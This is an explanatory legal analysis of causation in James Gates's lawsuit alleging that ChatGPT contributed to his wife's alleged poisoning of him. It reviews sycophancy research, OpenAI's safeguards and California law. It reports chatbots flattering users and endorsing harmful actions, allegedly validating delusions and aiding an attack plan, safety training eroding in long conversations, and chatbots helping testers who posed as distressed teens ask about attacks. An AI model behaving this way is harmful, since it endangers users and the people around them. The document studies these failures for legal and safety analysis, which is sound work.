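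## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Even if OpenAI owed James Gates a duty of care and the First Amendment does not protect the company, he still has to prove that ChatGPT's faults led to his injury. His account has four links:

1. Someone poisoned him.
2. That person was Cheryl Gates.
3. Her conversations with ChatGPT contributed to what she did.
4. A safer chatbot would have prevented it.

If any link fails, his claim for the injury fails too. His evidence has the most obvious gaps on the first two links, which have nothing to do with AI.

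### Why the civil case can go on without a conviction

A criminal jury can convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. In a civil case, Gates needs to show only that his account is more likely true than not, which Plaintiff Magazine, a publication for trial lawyers, describes as 51 percent confidence. California also lets nine of twelve jurors decide a civil case, while criminal verdicts must be unanimous. The two kinds of trial can therefore end differently. In 1995, a Los Angeles jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, but in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths.

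Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against Cheryl Gates before a jury heard the evidence. They reportedly had difficulty proving an overt act, but that matters less in the San Francisco civil case, where nobody has to prove attempted murder. However, James Gates's negligence claim requires an actual injury, which attempted murder does not. The missing samples and medical records could therefore weaken his case even more than they weakened the prosecution's.

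The standard of proof in civil cases is low, but suspicion alone does not meet it. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), cites rulings that a "mere possibility" of causation is not enough. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the defendant.

### The evidence of a poisoning

Gates's evidence for the first link is his description of the symptoms, the dates of two episodes, and a can that reportedly had residue in it. He has no blood or urine test from either episode, and no laboratory report on the can has become public.

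California courts require expert testimony when a cause is beyond common experience, as it usually is with an unexplained illness. Gates's expert would have to rely largely on Gates's memory of the symptoms. In lawsuits against suppliers of toxic materials, a plaintiff must identify each toxin, allege that it entered his body, and connect it to a specific illness. Those rules may not apply directly to OpenAI, but an expert would find it hard to give a confident opinion without the same facts.

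OpenAI's expert would look for other explanations. Energy drinks contain a lot of caffeine, which alone can cause jitteriness and a racing heart. Caffeine is a poor explanation for profound confusion or for an episode that reportedly lasted three days, but without tests, Gates can't rule out an infection or some other illness.

The main evidence against his wife is the handwritten note, her alleged research, and the items police collected. According to the affidavit quoted by NTD, those items were in "her work space at the residence", which suggests she could easily have reached drinks kept there. Some of the items may have innocent uses, particularly for a therapist who works with children. No public evidence shows who handled the drinks. James Gates found the note in September, so she could have written it after both alleged poisonings.

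Her own testimony might not fill the gap. North Carolina has no time limit for prosecuting felonies, so she could reasonably refuse to answer questions that might lead to new charges. California's rules of evidence don't let jurors draw any conclusion from such a refusal.

OpenAI can dispute that she poisoned anyone and also argue that, if she did, she alone is to blame. The law allows both arguments, though jurors may find them unconvincing together.

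### How four likely links can make an unlikely story

Suppose a juror thinks that each of the four links is 80% likely and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the others. The probability that all four are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

The first three links together are just over 51% likely, but adding the fourth brings the combined probability below half. For the whole story to be more likely than not, each link would have to be about 84% likely.

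The links are not independent, because the note makes it more likely both that someone poisoned James Gates and that his wife did it. If the juror were 95% sure of her role once convinced he was poisoned, the total would rise to about 49%, which is still not enough.

Judges tell jurors to decide whether the plaintiff has proved each element of a claim, and don't usually ask them to multiply the probabilities of the elements. A jury could therefore find every element proved even though the whole story is probably false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out this problem in 1977. California's system makes it slightly worse, because a different group of nine jurors can decide each question.

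This may help Gates less than it seems. On California's standard verdict form for negligence, jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. All four links fall within the second question, so a careful juror would have to consider them together.

### What counts as a substantial factor

Under California's test, a factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it helped bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution does not count, but the factor does not have to be the only cause. The defendant's conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

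The California Supreme Court preferred this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), partly because the older wording confused jurors. A 12-year-old boy had drowned while a couple was looking after him. The jury found the couple negligent but decided that their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The court thought the phrase could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest to the death. That concern applies to Gates's case too, because his wife's alleged act came last. A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), adds that a negligent defendant cannot escape responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

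To decide whether ChatGPT caused the harm, jurors would compare what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had been reasonably safe, not if it hadn't existed. If a reasonably safe chatbot would also have told Cheryl Gates that a plant was poisonous, ChatGPT's giving her that information cannot support her husband's claim, even if it was useful to her.

### Facts, plans and motives

OpenAI's main causation argument in the Florida State University cases is that ChatGPT only supplied public information. The company has told the federal court there that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

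How well this works depends on whether the chatbot supplied facts, tailored a plan to one couple's circumstances, or strengthened a motive.

The argument is most persuasive about facts. If Cheryl Gates would have found the same information with a search engine, ChatGPT's answers made no difference. NTD reports that investigators believed she had used ChatGPT "and other online tools", which suggests that she knew how to use alternatives. But OpenAI would have to persuade jurors that she would have found the information, not just that she could have. Some people give up when a search takes effort or the results are frightening.

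The best-known exchanges in the complaint concern a toxic plant, but police alleged that she put prescription medications in a drink. Even a reckless answer about the plant could not have caused an injury from medications. Police also said she had researched medications with ChatGPT, so those messages matter much more than the ones quoted in most news reports.

Messages sent after the second alleged poisoning, on 18 August, could not have caused either poisoning, and only the first four days of research could have contributed to the first.

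A tailored plan is different because no public source contains one. A library may have a book about medicines, but no book there combines that information with one family's routines and the shops near their house. The Decoder reports that the plaintiffs in the Florida case describe ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations. According to CyberScoop, the complaint alleges that the accused student had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, which could recall earlier ones. Even though every fact was available separately, he might not have put them together without help.

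To prove this kind of contribution, Gates needs the text of the alleged plan and evidence that his wife followed it. If she bought something soon after the chatbot suggested it, that would be strong evidence. If she bought things the chatbot never mentioned, or already owned what it suggested, the plan may have had no effect.

The argument that ChatGPT only provided public information is very weak against a claim that it contributed to a motive. Cheryl Gates could not have read on any website that her husband was spying on her. The Adams case depends on the same kind of claim. Fortune reported that ChatGPT agreed with Stein-Erik Soelberg that a printer at home was a surveillance device and that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him.

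But motive is hard to prove. The couple were already discussing divorce, and her husband's lawyers describe her "increasing mistrust", which implies she already mistrusted him to some degree. Gates would have to show that the chatbot turned ordinary marital suspicion into something that could lead to a poisoning, or at least that it was the deciding factor. Her messages to friends from before and after she began confiding in ChatGPT might help him show this.

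### Experiments on sycophancy and conflict

Experiments can show whether an agreeable chatbot changes how people treat each other, but not whether one changed Cheryl Gates. The most relevant experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. People endorsed 39% of the actions described in about 3,000 requests for advice. The models endorsed 48% more, which seems to mean percentage points and would put them at about 87%. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be wrong. The models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. When given statements about potentially harmful actions, including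 deception and illegal acts, the models endorsed the actions 47% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

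| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" (seven-point scale) | Willingness to repair the conflict (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The table compares people who received supportive replies with those who received critical ones. Telling participants that a reply came from AI did not protect them from its influence. The effects also remained after the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to obviously vulnerable people. This helps James Gates's case, since his wife was a working professional. Supportive replies may have had these effects because they mentioned the other person, and that person's point of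 view, less often than critical replies did.

The study is much weaker evidence about violence. Its participants discussed fairly minor disputes, and being slow to apologise is very different from wanting to hurt someone. It mostly measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and the effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. Months of conversation might have a larger effect than the study's eight rounds, or a smaller one if users get used to the flattery and discount it.

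The comparison group is also a problem for a court. Half the participants used a chatbot that disapproved of them, so part of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people less sure of themselves. A reasonably designed chatbot would probably be more neutral. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

The evidence is far from what Gates needs. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones. Supportive replies therefore doubled the share who did neither, from 25% to 50%. If supportive replies made nobody more willing to apologise or admit fault, about half of those who did neither after receiving one held back because of it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal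 appeals court applying California law required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because only then would the drug be more likely than not to have caused the defect in a particular case. The doubling in this study falls just short of that threshold, and it concerns missing apologies rather than the harm Gates alleges.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested something closer to a conversation about a marriage by giving models both sides of the same moral conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever side was asking that it was not in the wrong. If James Gates had described the marriage to the same chatbot, it might well have agreed with him too.

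Two 2026 studies used real conversations. In one, *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but the rates were higher when people discussed relationships. Claude's replies sometimes validated stories of persecution and passed firm moral judgments on people who weren't there. That is close to what Gates alleges, but the replies don't show what users went on to do.

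Jared Moore and colleagues, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They judged that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The logs include the long conversations that laboratory experiments miss. But the study included only people who reported harm and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many users would have become delusional without a chatbot.

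Results for GPT-4o are now mainly evidence about the past, and they do not perfectly match this case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, according to their 2025 preprint, while Cheryl Gates allegedly used the model in summer 2025, after several updates.

Later models have scored better on their makers' own tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that prompts designed to produce sycophantic replies did so less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier model for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic had them continue old conversations that had already gone wrong, they changed course appropriately in only 10% to 37% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these.

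### Whether a safer chatbot would have prevented it

Gates could describe several safer chatbots, such as one that refused to discuss how to disguise a poison, or one that questioned his wife's suspicions about him months earlier. Each raises a different question about what she would have done.

Some evidence suggests that companies could have built a more cautious model at the time. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models in simulated conversations with increasingly delusional users, and the models' results varied widely. But the models did worse when a user only hinted at a harmful purpose, so a woman who said she was protecting herself would have been one of the harder cases even for a good model.

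If ChatGPT had refused, she might have stopped, asked again with a better excuse, or used another chatbot. The alleged research lasted almost three months, which favours OpenAI because someone that persistent is less likely to give up after one refusal. Gates could reply that the research lasted that long because ChatGPT kept answering.

A chatbot that challenged the suspicions of James Gates's wife might have done more good. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But that chatbot could cite public evidence, whereas ChatGPT could not check whether Gates was spying on his wife and could only have suggested other explanations.

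She might also have stopped confiding in a chatbot that disagreed with her. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who received supportive replies said they were about 13% more likely to use the same source again. The finding supports the charge that OpenAI profited from agreement, but it also suggests that she might have left a more sceptical ChatGPT for a rival.

### Whether a deliberate crime breaks the chain

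Even if Gates proves all four links, OpenAI would still argue that the alleged poisoning was a superseding cause. This is a later event, such as a deliberate crime, that breaks the legal connection between a defendant's conduct and the harm.

OpenAI would have to prove this defence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), which covers deliberate and criminal acts, it would need to show two things. The first is that Cheryl Gates committed such an act after OpenAI's conduct. The second is that OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act.

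The defence therefore depends mostly on how broadly a court describes the crime. Few people would have predicted that a school therapist in Charlotte would poison an energy drink, but rulings on third-party misconduct in general, collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), require only that the defendant could foresee the general character of the harm. OpenAI's rules and monitoring would again make it hard for the company to argue that violence by a user was unforeseeable.

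In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), a California appeals court held that "extraordinary" means unforeseeable in this context. OpenAI might argue that poisoning one's husband is extraordinary because ordinary people would not do it, but under that definition almost any serious crime would excuse a careless defendant.

Judges also consider whether the later act was independent of the situation that the defendant created, which gives Gates another reason to emphasise motive. If ChatGPT supplied only facts, the crime looks like his wife's independent decision. If ChatGPT's months of agreeing with her helped convince her that he was dangerous, the crime looks more like a result of the design he complains about. His argument about motive is the hardest to prove, but it would be the most useful against this defence.

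Even if the defence fails, Cheryl Gates's alleged part in the harm could greatly reduce what OpenAI has to pay. In California, a negligent defendant pays only its own percentage of damages for pain, fear and similar losses. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a case over an attack in a bar's car park, the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim, so the bar had to pay only 20% of those damages. Such losses may make up much of James Gates's claim, since he has no hospital bills from either episode. Jurors could decide that ChatGPT was a substantial factor and still assign most of the fault to Cheryl Gates, who is not a defendant and would not have to pay her share.

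## Whether safeguards for vulnerable users protect other people

To show that a safer chatbot would have prevented the harm, James Gates has to say what OpenAI should have built. Most of the safeguards OpenAI has announced since 2025 are meant to identify users who are in distress or under 18. His wife was an adult, and it is unclear whether she would have seemed distressed.

Gates's lawyers describe Cheryl as a working professional, but they also accuse the chatbot, in a passage quoted by the Daily Pioneer, of "feeding Cheryl's increasing mistrust and delusions". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. OpenAI has designed safeguards for people with delusions, but it offers much less protection to the husband of a user who seems well.

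### What kind of user Cheryl Gates may have been

Cheryl Gates may have done nothing to her husband, in which case no safeguard failed him. If his allegations are true, her state of mind has three plausible explanations, and each calls for a different safeguard.

She may have had no lasting vulnerability. Millions of users have a job, children and a failing marriage, and the strain of a divorce is not an illness. A system that separated vulnerable users from ordinary ones would have correctly classified her as ordinary. Protecting her husband would have required a safeguard that applies to all users, such as a default model that avoids taking sides when it has heard from only one spouse.

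She may instead have become vulnerable during the divorce, or through the conversations themselves. Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario whose lawsuit is among the coordinated California cases, says the latter happened to him. According to his complaint, quoted in Fortune (2025), he had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years and had no history of mental illness before it drew him into delusions. Cheryl Gates also allegedly began with routine questions. A check when a user opens an account would not detect vulnerability that develops later, so a chatbot has to detect changes in that user's messages over time and stop reinforcing the new belief.

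The last explanation is ordinary ill intent. If a user is mentally well and wants to hurt a spouse, supportive language and a helpline referral won't protect the spouse. To do that, the chatbot would have to refuse dangerous help, and OpenAI would have to review the account and, in a serious case, call the police.

James Gates has good reason to prefer the explanation that she became vulnerable. It fits his claim that ChatGPT amplified her suspicions and lets him argue that OpenAI's distress detection should have worked. If the logs instead show a calm adult lying about why she was asking, there was no distress to detect, and jurors would probably assign more of the fault to her. He could still argue that ChatGPT should have refused, but he would then rely on the content of its answers, where OpenAI's free speech defence is strongest.

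### What OpenAI's safeguards detect

OpenAI has responded to lawsuits over harm to non-users partly by describing its safeguards for users. When Jane Doe sued over her stalker, a spokesperson said the company had improved ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, "de-escalate conversations, and guide people toward real-world support", Bloomberg Government reported. After the estate of Suzanne Adams sued, OpenAI cited crisis hotlines, safer models for sensitive conversations, and parental controls, according to WTOP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). Parental controls would have done little to protect Adams, because the user was her 56-year-old son.

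The table sets out the main safeguards. The date in the last column is that of the second alleged poisoning.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | In place by 18 August 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive replies and crisis lines | Talk of suicide or self-harm | Withholds instructions and suggests a helpline | Yes |
| Break reminders | A very long session | Suggests a pause | Yes |
| Routing to another model | Signs of acute distress | Has a more careful model reply | No |
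| Parental controls | Signs of distress on a linked teenager's account | Alerts a parent | No |
| Age prediction | Signs that the user is under 18 | Restricts sensitive content | No |
| Trusted Contact | Serious talk of self-harm | Lets reviewers alert an adult the user has chosen | No |
| Safety summaries | Earlier signs of self-harm or harm to others | Carries those signs forward to later replies | No |

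Routing might have helped James Gates most if it had existed earlier, because it could have moved his wife off GPT-4o. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was starting to send some conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It said these models apply safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). But its example of a trigger was acute distress, and a user asking practical questions about a plant may not show any.

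Age prediction, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, estimates whether a user is a minor from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person uses it. If the system had correctly classed Cheryl Gates as an adult, it would not have applied the stricter limits for minors.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that involves someone outside the conversation. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before any alert goes out. mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions* reports that OpenAI aims to finish that review within an hour. The alert leaves out what the user wrote, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

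Married users may well choose their husband or wife as their contact. The feature would then alert the spouse that the user might be suicidal, but it has no equivalent alert for a user who is thinking of hurting the spouse. Adding one would not be simple, because the user picks the contact, and someone planning violence is unlikely to choose the target or anyone likely to warn the target.

Safety summaries are the only item in the table that also covers danger to other people. OpenAI described them in May 2026 as a way to recognise risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This suggests the company can track warning signs without making ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people, which weakens the argument that protecting non-users would place a heavy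 burden on ordinary users.

By August 2025, OpenAI had a separate system that sent human reviewers conversations about planned violence. In a post describing the system that month, OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the chatbot might give a suicide hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

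This admission may be useful to James Gates. OpenAI made it eight days after the second alleged poisoning, but wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, so it probably knew earlier that summer. The weakness is also not specific to conversations about suicide. If a long exchange can weaken a model's training not to help with self-harm, OpenAI could foresee the same problem in a long exchange about a husband. Gates would still have to show that his wife's individual conversations were long, because three months of short, separate chats might not have this effect.

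### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The approximate numbers in the last column are based on ChatGPT's total of about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
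| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. The estimates are more than a year old, and the company does not appear to have published newer ones, although it has since changed its models and gained users.

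The October post has no estimate of how many users talk about hurting someone else. The closest public figure is the number of police referrals, which gives little idea of how many threats users made. A company usually measures a problem before it tries to reduce it, and by October OpenAI had at least begun to measure danger to users.

The categories also fit Cheryl Gates poorly. OpenAI said that its definitions covered "isolated delusions" but that it had begun with psychosis and mania, which are more severe. A belief that one's husband is spying could be true, and if it were false, it would be an isolated delusion at most.

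In a sample conversation from OpenAI, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model replies kindly but firmly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. ChatGPT can be sure that aircraft don't steal thoughts, but it could not be sure that a belief about James Gates was false, which makes the same kind of reply harder to give.

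Clinicians found that in difficult conversations, the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o about severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. In automated tests of the mental health conversations, 92% of its replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable, so the precise figures deserve some caution.

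All of these tests measure whether a reply suited the user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one that checks whether the model avoids forbidden content when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, report separate tests for requests to help with violent crime. A model could do well on both kinds of test and still mishandle a conversation in which a user has a false belief about a real person and then asks a dangerous question.

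OpenAI's October 2025 revision of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, could protect other people more directly. It made clearer that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress. A chatbot that followed both rules would be slower to agree that a user's husband was plotting against her. Because the revision came after Cheryl Gates's arrest, her husband can use it to show that such rules were possible, but not to prove how GPT-4o behaved.

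### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, a chatbot law passed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, also focuses on the user. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, though OpenAI could argue that it is a general-purpose tool.

An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. None of these duties covers violence against other people.

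From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year to its Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services. The law does not require figures on users who threaten others. AB 1988, a California bill, comes closer to covering non-users because it would make a chatbot pause after a user repeatedly states an intent to harm themselves or others.

However, the right to sue under SB 243 is broader than its safety rules. Any "person who suffers injury in fact" because of a violation can sue, whether or not they used the chatbot, and can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a company had no suicide protocol and a suicidal user killed his mother and then himself, her estate could at least argue that the missing protocol led to both deaths.

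James Gates could not make that argument, because SB 243 took effect after the events in Charlotte and nobody has suggested that his wife was suicidal. But OpenAI could not defeat his negligence claim by pointing to the law. The duties in SB 243 are in addition to those under other laws, so a company that follows it can still be careless about a danger the legislature did not mention.

### Who is asking, what they ask and who could get hurt

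An adult with a steady job might spend weeks complaining to a chatbot about her husband, then ask about a poison and say she is afraid he might use it on her. She may be telling the truth. A safeguard could respond to who she is, what she asks, or who could get hurt.

A safeguard based on who she is would do nothing, because she is an adult with no obvious illness. If it detected distress, it would probably offer her a helpline, which is a reasonable response if she is frightened but would do little to protect her husband if she is dangerous. Treating distress as a sign of violence would also be unfair. Most people with serious mental illness are not violent, and OpenAI's figures imply that more than half a million users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Restricting all of them as potential attackers would mostly punish sick people for asking for help.

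OpenAI's rules on violence focus on what the user asks for. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI said it trains models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could materially help someone commit violence. The models may still answer neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out detailed steps that could enable harm. A frightened spouse's question is preventive, so this rule would let ChatGPT answer it in general terms. OpenAI acknowledged that the line between harmless and harmful uses "can be subtle".

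A user's stated intention can change how a model should respond. The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, has an example in which a model helps a user find a shop that sells steak knives but refuses if the user has just said they want to kill their mother. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes the same point with a user who asks how to whittle a knife to kill their sister. It allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says it was a joke.

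These rules help when a user states a bad purpose, but James Gates's wife allegedly gave a good one. When a user's purpose is uncertain, the constitution suggests imagining the same message coming from a thousand different people and choosing the best response to all of them. For poisons, that would probably mean answering anyone's questions about danger and symptoms but never explaining how to conceal a poisoning.

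A rule applied to each message separately will miss a danger that is apparent only when the messages are read together. According to Fortune (2026), the Florida State University plaintiffs say this happened with the accused student, whom ChatGPT allegedly advised on when and where there would be the most potential victims.

The remaining option is to check who could get hurt if the user's account is false. In the example, the chatbot would detect that the user keeps describing one man in hostile terms and that her new question concerns a way of hurting someone in a household. It would then check whether its answer could endanger him, regardless of her age or mental health.

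Such a safeguard would miss attacks on people who never come up in the conversation, including the crowd in Tallahassee. It could also restrict the wrong person, because a woman with a violent husband would also write about one man for weeks, describe him as a threat, and ask how he might harm her.

But the chatbot does not have to decide which of them is dangerous. She could get hurt if she is telling the truth, and he could if she is lying, but an answer that helps a possible victim and includes no information about concealment is safe in both cases. This approach is less effective against a user who already knows how to do harm and wants encouragement, so the chatbot would also have to avoid endorsing her view of him.

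The Model Spec offers some protection to people other than the user. Its 2025 versions instructed models to try to prevent imminent harm to anyone by pointing out the danger and suggesting help, but not to search for hidden dangers, accuse the user, or contact the authorities on their own initiative. This is a sensible way to treat honest users, but a user who disguised a plan to harm someone as fear would often go unchallenged unless OpenAI's separate monitoring detected the plan.

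### Tests of refusal, intent and context

In March 2026 the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN published tests of ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as teenage boys who showed signs of distress, then asked about past attacks, possible targets and weapons. Eight of the ten usually gave some help, and Claude discouraged violence most reliably.

The result is worrying because the warning signs were fairly obvious. If most chatbots helped a distressed teenager who was asking about targets, the problem isn't only that users can disguise their intent. But the researchers were looking for failures, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The testers also posed as teenagers, so their results don't show what the chatbots would have told a woman in her forties with a believable reason for asking. The group's 2025 report on ChatGPT, *Fake Friend*,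 is also of limited use here. More than half of 1,200 answers to supposed 13-year-olds contained harmful content, but the subjects were self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, which mainly endanger the user.

The simulations by Au Yeung and colleagues come closer to testing whether a chatbot follows a user's intent. The researchers ran eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help. The models did worse when users hinted than when they spoke openly, so they would probably miss many of the conversations that matter most to someone like James Gates.

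A safety rating can also depend on how much the evaluator knows about the user. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) prepared six questions on each of eight themes in health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. Professionals in those fields then described imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

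Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point for health answers and hardly changed for financial ones. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots.

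In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the client to each question, since real users often explain their circumstances. This raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from an evaluator who knew nothing about them. The facts that professionals considered most relevant and the ones that users said they would be most likely to mention did not produce significantly different ratings, because the two lists were nearly the same. Users may therefore be quite good at knowing what to disclose, but a few sentences of disclosure are not enough to eliminate the difference between the two evaluators' ratings.

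Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. They also tested single exchanges, without the memory or long history that Gates's lawyers complain about.

The study concerns danger to the person who asks, and applying it to non-users could be misleading. When evaluators knew the circumstances of clients with low vulnerability, their ratings stayed the same or rose by up to one point. An evaluator who learned that a question about poison came from a children's therapist with a steady job might also conclude that the answer was safer than it looked. The answer might well be safer for her, but her circumstances don't show whether it is safe for her husband.

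A similar experiment could measure danger to non-users. The evaluator would also receive a profile of the person the user was writing about, and rate whether the same answer was safe for both people. Researchers could also vary whether the user's fear was genuine. A chatbot that scored well on every version would give answers that protect both an abused wife and an unsuspecting husband.

### When the user's crisis is the danger

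Safeguards meant for users can still protect other people if a user is dangerous because they are in crisis. The Adams case is the clearest example. According to WTOP, the estate claims that ChatGPT never suggested that Stein-Erik Soelberg see a mental health professional and did not decline to "engage in delusional content". If ChatGPT had challenged his delusions and he had got help, his mother, who featured in them, might also be alive.

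The estate also claims that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when a conversation involved self-harm or "imminent real-world harm", according to Fortune. If this is true, the same design decision endangered both the user and the people around him. A safeguard that worked for the user would then also have protected his mother, without a separate one for her.

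In a less tragic case, a New Jersey lawsuit says Rita Chesterton exchanged 1,600 chats with ChatGPT in nine days and developed delusions about autism, according to New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*. During a breakdown, she allegedly threatened to hurt and kill the people around her. She averaged nearly 180 chats a day, many at night, so OpenAI could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing anything about her relatives.

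This kind of protection works only if the user accepts help, which a delusional person may not do. When Doe pleaded with her stalker to see a professional, he allegedly cited ChatGPT's favorable assessment of his sanity. The crisis also has to be visible. Soelberg's was, but Cheryl Gates's alleged suspicions about money and spying may not have been.

James Gates can therefore use the Adams argument only if his wife's suspicions grew into beliefs that ChatGPT should have recognised as unfounded. In that case, a less agreeable chatbot might have protected him without treating him as a possible victim. Better distress detection would have made no difference if she was well and wanted to hurt him.

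OpenAI creates a problem for itself when it answers non-users' claims by describing its care for distressed users. Training the chatbot to respond to distress is relevant to the Adams case only if it would have made Adams safer. But if working safeguards protect the people a user lives with, OpenAI can foresee danger to them when the safeguards fail, and foreseeability is a large part of what Adams's estate has to prove.
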